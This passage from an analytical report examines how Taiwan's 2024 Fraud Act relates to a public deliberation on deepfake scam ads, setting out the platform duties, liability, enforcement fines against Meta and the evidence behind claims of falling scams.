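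Tang also asked the companies to let the AI Evaluation Center test their language models. One sample test checked whether a model translated "potato" with the word people use in Taiwan rather than the mainland Chinese one. Meta said anyone could download and test its open models, and agreed to show the centre's standards to its product teams. It warned against judging a general-purpose model as if it were a finished product for Taiwan. OpenAI said it could probably offer something similar to its existing access programme for researchers, but had to ask the team that ran it.

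Anita Chen of Google said that submitting models for evaluation could conflict with privacy, security and trade secret protection, and that the European Union's AI Act did not require it. Google preferred to publish documentation on a model's intended uses and known risks. Tang replied that the centre only needed to be able to send the model prompts shortly before release, and did not need the model itself. Chen pointed out that the written question had asked companies to "submit the model", and promised to take the clarified request back to her team. Microsoft said that it licensed its language model from another company and was probably not in a position to comment.

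Tang counted two commitments, from OpenAI and Meta, and hoped Google would make one within the 14 days participants had to add to the transcript. The published version contains none from Google. The ministry wrote in its results report that the companies "expressed a positive attitude" towards having their models evaluated, but did not mention Google's reservations or Microsoft's refusal to comment. Lin also told the British officials that everyone had reacted positively, but he added that only Meta and OpenAI had tentatively agreed, making his account closer to the transcript than the ministry's.

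## Whether the assembly shaped the Fraud Act, and what the law has done

### From the assembly to the Act

The cabinet approved the bill that became the Fraud Act on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly and three weeks after Tang met the companies. The legislature passed it on 12 July (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*), and the president promulgated it on 31 July. Most of the platforms' duties started later. The Ministry of Digital Affairs named the first platforms in September and brought detailed rules into force on 30 November, according to *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). The duty to verify and disclose advertisers' identities began on 1 January 2025, according to Winkler Partners.

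Forty-seven days is very little time to write such a law from scratch, especially as it also covers banks, telecoms companies, prison sentences and help for victims, so some of the drafting had probably begun before the assembly. A dated draft of the platform provisions from before 23 March would show what the assembly added. Without one, the best evidence is that Tang was already calling for wider platform liability before the assembly, telling the Global Taiwan Institute that without it "there's no amount of watermark that can work alone". Tang compared this to holding the producers of ozone-depleting chemicals liable. The ministry therefore did not get the idea of platform liability from the assembly, though the assembly could have influenced other provisions or helped the idea win support.

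The bill also seems to have become tougher after it left the cabinet. Chin, in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*, reported a maximum fine of NT$25 million for platforms that ignored removal orders, while the Act allows fines of up to NT$100 million in serious cases.

### What platforms must do

總統府 (2024), Taiwan's Presidential Office, published the full text in its gazette. The Act applies to online advertising platforms that serve Taiwan and exceed a size set by the ministry. The first list consisted of Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, LINE and TikTok, and the ministry added Meta's Threads in 2025. Their main duties are:

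- **Legal representative (Article 29).** A foreign platform with no office in Taiwan must appoint someone there to receive legal documents and help it comply.
- **Identity verification (Article 30).** The platform must check who places and who pays for each advertisement, using digital signatures or something comparably secure. It must also have a fraud prevention plan and publish a transparency report every year.
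- **Disclosure (Article 31).** Each advertisement must carry a label identifying it as one, information about who placed and paid for it, and a notice if it uses a deepfake or AI-generated image of a person.
- **Removal (Article 32).** Once the platform knows that an advertisement is fraudulent or clearly involves fraud, it must take it down or restrict it, give the advertiser's details to the police, and suspend the advertiser. After an official notice it has 24 hours to deal with the advertisement.

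Platforms that fail to verify or disclose identities face fines of NT$200,000 to NT$5 million, or up to NT$25 million in serious cases. Those that ignore a removal notice face fines of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, or up to the NT$100 million maximum if the violation is serious. The ministry can then also convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to slow the platform's traffic. If the platform still does not comply, the ministry can have it blocked.

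The Act let the cabinet choose when the powers to slow (throttle) and block platforms would start. Tang later said that the government had put throttling "into effect last year". But in June 2025 Winkler Partners noted that the ministry had not yet issued the criteria for a serious violation, on which throttling depends.

### When a platform owes compensation

Suppose a retired teacher sees a Facebook advertisement in which a deepfake of a famous businessman recommends an investment group. She joins and loses NT$5 million. Whether Meta owes her anything depends mainly on what it knew about the advertisement and what it did next.

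Suppose police notify Meta of a scam advertisement at noon on Monday, and a woman sees it still running on Wednesday and loses NT$5 million. Meta has missed the deadline for removing it, so it is jointly and severally liable with whoever placed and paid for the advertisement. She can claim the full amount from Meta, which would have to try to recover the money from the scammers.

If a fraud victim sees the advertisement on Sunday, and Meta removes it on Monday evening, suspends the advertiser and gives the police the required details, Meta owes her nothing under Article 32. She can still sue the scammers if they can be found.

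The duty to act begins when the platform knows about the fraud, so an official notice is not strictly necessary. If Meta's own reviewers had recognised the scam on Sunday and left it up, Meta could be liable without hearing from the police. The teacher would find it hard to prove what the reviewers knew.

If Meta never checked the advertiser's identity but did not know about the scam, the ministry can fine it. But the teacher has no claim under Article 32, because its liability rule covers only failures to remove, report and suspend. This gap is significant because identity checks are meant to stop scams before anyone sees them.

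The case is hardest if she sees the advertisement before the notice, Meta misses the deadline, and she transfers the money on Friday. The Act makes platforms liable to people who suffer a loss because they believed the advertisement, but does not specify whether they must have seen it after the deadline. A court would probably have to consider whether prompt removal would have prevented her loss.

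The Act does make suing cheaper. Victims don't have to pay court fees up front. If the teacher asks the court to freeze a defendant's assets, the court can't require more than a tenth of her claim, or NT$500,000, as security.

### Wrongful removal and free expression

These rules give platforms a reason to remove too much. A platform that leaves up a scam may owe a victim millions, but if it harms a legitimate advertiser while carrying out the Act's anti-fraud measures, Article 38 protects it from compensation claims. Articles 27 to 40 give that advertiser no special appeal procedure.

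Article 33 covers any content on a listed platform, not only advertising. If the police or a relevant authority notifies the platform of suspected fraud, it must restrict or remove the content, and the article does not require a court order. In emergencies, Article 42 also lets officials order internet providers to block fraudulent websites, though a mistaken block could take a legitimate business offline. Blocking was already common. The Ministry of Digital Affairs counted 65,453 fraudulent domains blocked in 2023 and 2024 through a voluntary scheme that carries out court and government orders.

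There are reasonable replies to these objections. Fraud is a much narrower category than misinformation, and officials can often ask the person shown in an advertisement whether it is genuine. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the public reported 623,007 suspicious messages to its website between September 2024 and February 2026, and the people impersonated or the responsible agencies confirmed 301,440 of them as scams. The ministry therefore does not appear to treat every report as proof. Article 32 requires platforms to be objective and diligent when suspending accounts, and the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 33. The identity rules apply only to people who pay for advertising, so they do not stop anyone from posting anonymously.

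These safeguards make political abuse less likely but do little for a small shop that loses a week's sales to a mistaken removal. The removal figures from the ministry and Meta do not show how often this happens.

### Which provisions could have come from the assembly

The table compares the Act's main provisions with the proposals in the published survey.

| Provision in the Act | Closest survey proposal |
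|---|---|
| Disclosure of deepfake or AI-generated images of people in advertisements | Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content |
| Suspension of fraudulent advertisers | Suspension of serious offenders' accounts until review |
| Fines for platforms | Heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity |
| Advertiser identity verification | None |
| Removal within 24 hours of notice | None |
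| Joint and several liability for victims' losses | None |
| Slowing or blocking a platform's traffic | None |

Some of the matches are only approximate. The survey question was about fining platforms that misuse AI, whereas the Act fines them over scam advertisements whether or not anyone used AI. The 2023 rule explains the identity checks, 24-hour removal and liability much better than the assembly does, because it had already imposed versions of all three for securities advertisements.

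Participants in the discussions asked how the government would enforce fines against foreign companies. Requiring a legal representative partly addresses this problem and may be another link between the assembly and the Act, but anyone drafting the bill would have faced the same problem.

Tang has since described a vote that does not match the published survey. In one account, Tang said participants had discussed mandatory digital signatures, liability for investment scams, and slowing connections to TikTok if it rejected the liability rules. In another, Tang said three ideas "survived the final vote", with more than 85% happy with the bundle and the rest able to live with it. The published results contain no such bundle. They also can't show that everyone else could live with a proposal, because some of the people who did not agree opposed it.

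Tang may have been thinking of the group discussions. Ministry staff read the records of these while drafting the bill, and some groups may well have proposed these measures, but a figure of 85% support would have to come from a survey question.

Tang has also said, "These were not my ministerial ideas. They were people's ideas." On the question of liability, this is hard to reconcile with what Tang told the Global Taiwan Institute before the assembly. The ministry's milder claim that the bill is in line with public feedback is easier to defend because it does not imply that the feedback came first.

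According to Tang, the public support shown by the assembly "convinced the parliament", where no party had a majority. This is possible. The bill passed in nine weeks, and evidence of agreement across parties could have helped. But cracking down on scammers is popular anyway, and neither Chin nor Chung mentioned the assembly when reporting on the bill. Legislators citing the assembly in debate would be better evidence. The assembly most likely helped the ministry argue for a law it already wanted, and may have strengthened the case for deepfake labels and account suspensions.

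### Enforcement

The ministry was slow to issue fines. Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, but the Criminal Investigation Bureau complained of an "endless loop" in which police kept finding scams and Meta acted only when notified, as Taiwan News reported. Lin Yi-jing, then deputy minister, replied that the ministry had not yet received a report on the matter from the Interior Ministry.

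The first fines followed in May 2025, for two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. The ministry's English announcement, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*, gives the fines as NT$50,000 each. The Chinese original, which the cabinet's consumer protection committee republished as *有關Meta所營Facebook平臺涉及廣告資訊揭露不全 數位發展部依法裁處* (2025), gives NT$500,000 each, or NT$1 million in total. The Chinese figure must be right, because the minimum fine for this violation is NT$200,000.

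In June the ministry fined Meta another NT$15 million over 23 cases of incomplete information about advertisers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Meta fined NT$15 million for lack of transparency about advertisers* (2025). In August it fined Meta NT$2.5 million for late removals. Meta explained that Taipei's city government had sent its notices on paper, so staff had to type out long web addresses and confused characters such as 1 and l or 0 and O. The Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta anyway, but let local governments send notices electronically from September. Fines for 2025 came to NT$18.5 million, or about US$600,000, a trivial amount for a company of Meta's size.

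The legislature amended the Act in December 2025, mostly to punish scammers more severely. For example, it lowered the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million, as Chen and Lin (2025) reported in *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties*. The legislature also passed a resolution urging the ministry to supervise advertising platforms more strictly and to set up local customer service.

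In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta twice on the same day, NT$5 million each time, once over the disclosure of AI-generated or deepfake images of people and once over its handling of scam advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of the links in official notices within 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. That is a good record if accurate, but it excludes scams that nobody reported. A small share of late removals can also matter. If Meta received 10,000 notices in a month, 1% would be 100 advertisements.

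Lai Shyh-bao and other opposition legislators held a press conference the day after Meta's reply. They cited fraud losses of NT$164.3 billion over two years, put Meta's share of scam advertisements at 90%, and calculated that the ministry's fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢*. Lai wanted to make platforms open branch offices in Taiwan so that they could not avoid joint liability. The fines look small beside the losses, but a 90% share of scam advertisements does not mean Meta accounts for 90% of the losses, because many scams do not start with an advertisement.

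### The claim of a 94% fall

Tang has repeatedly said that deepfake scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, and in one talk described the problem as "all but solved". In different talks, Tang has applied the figure to deepfake investment scams, deepfake impersonation scams and, in the most precise version, impersonation scam advertisements within 12 months of the law taking effect.

The figure probably comes from the ministry's automated scans of advertising platforms, which began in December 2023. The table combines results from the ministry's reports to the legislature in March 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. The first row gives the highest weekly value for each category, and the other rows give weekly averages.

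| Period | Impersonation advertisements found | High-risk investment advertisements found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest week in 2024 | 38,139 | 77,484 |
| January 2025 | 902 | 5,282 |
| September 2025 | 1,685 | 837 |
| February 2026 | 382 | 237 |

The reports do not give the exact figure of 94%, but they show falls of 93% to 99%. Using the worst week as the baseline makes the decline look larger, but it is still very large. It suggests that people in Taiwan now see far fewer of these advertisements, though some may go undetected because scammers have learned to avoid the scans. Huang Ya-ping, a senior official at the ministry, acknowledged in June 2025 that scammers' tactics kept changing, as Taipei Times (2025) reported.

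The timing does not fit Tang's account well. Impersonation advertisements had fallen by 98% by January 2025, when the identity duties began, and most of that fall happened in 2024. The weekly average for September was 87% higher than January's. Platforms may have acted early because they knew the law was coming, so the law could still deserve some of the credit.

However, Taiwan's financial regulator recorded 23,330 investment scam advertisements through its reporting arrangement with Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025, 7.1% more than a year earlier, according to the financial news site cnYES. The increase could reflect better reporting rather than more scams.

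Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 380,000 a month, according to *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. In the first half of 2026 it removed more than 3.1 million, or over 500,000 a month, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). Scammers are clearly still trying to advertise, even if fewer of their advertisements reach the public. The same article reports a 733% rise in scams that use one-page shopping sites, so some scammers may have switched methods.

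Financial losses have fallen much less than 94%. In April 2026 they were NT$4.93 billion, down 36% from a year earlier, while cases fell by 13%, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026), an automated summary of Interior Ministry figures. The legislators' two-year total averages NT$6.8 billion a month. Police recorded losses of only NT$8.88 billion in all of 2023, so a change in how officials count losses probably explains at least part of the apparent increase since then. These totals cover every kind of fraud, so deepfake scams could have fallen much faster, but there are no separate loss figures for deepfakes to show whether they did.

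It is also hard to say how much of any improvement the Act caused, because Taiwan introduced tougher sentences, bank account controls, AI scanning and a public reporting website at around the same time. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US defence research centre DKI APCSS, credits this wider campaign with halving losses from online scams in its first year. Scam calls and texts fell by 37% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026). The advertising rules do not cover calls and texts, so something else was probably reducing fraud too.

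To credit the assembly with preventing scams, one would need to know which provisions the Act would have lacked without it and how many scams those provisions prevented. Deepfake labels are among the provisions more likely to have depended on the assembly, but there is no separate estimate of their effect, and the ministry was still fining Meta over them in August 2026.
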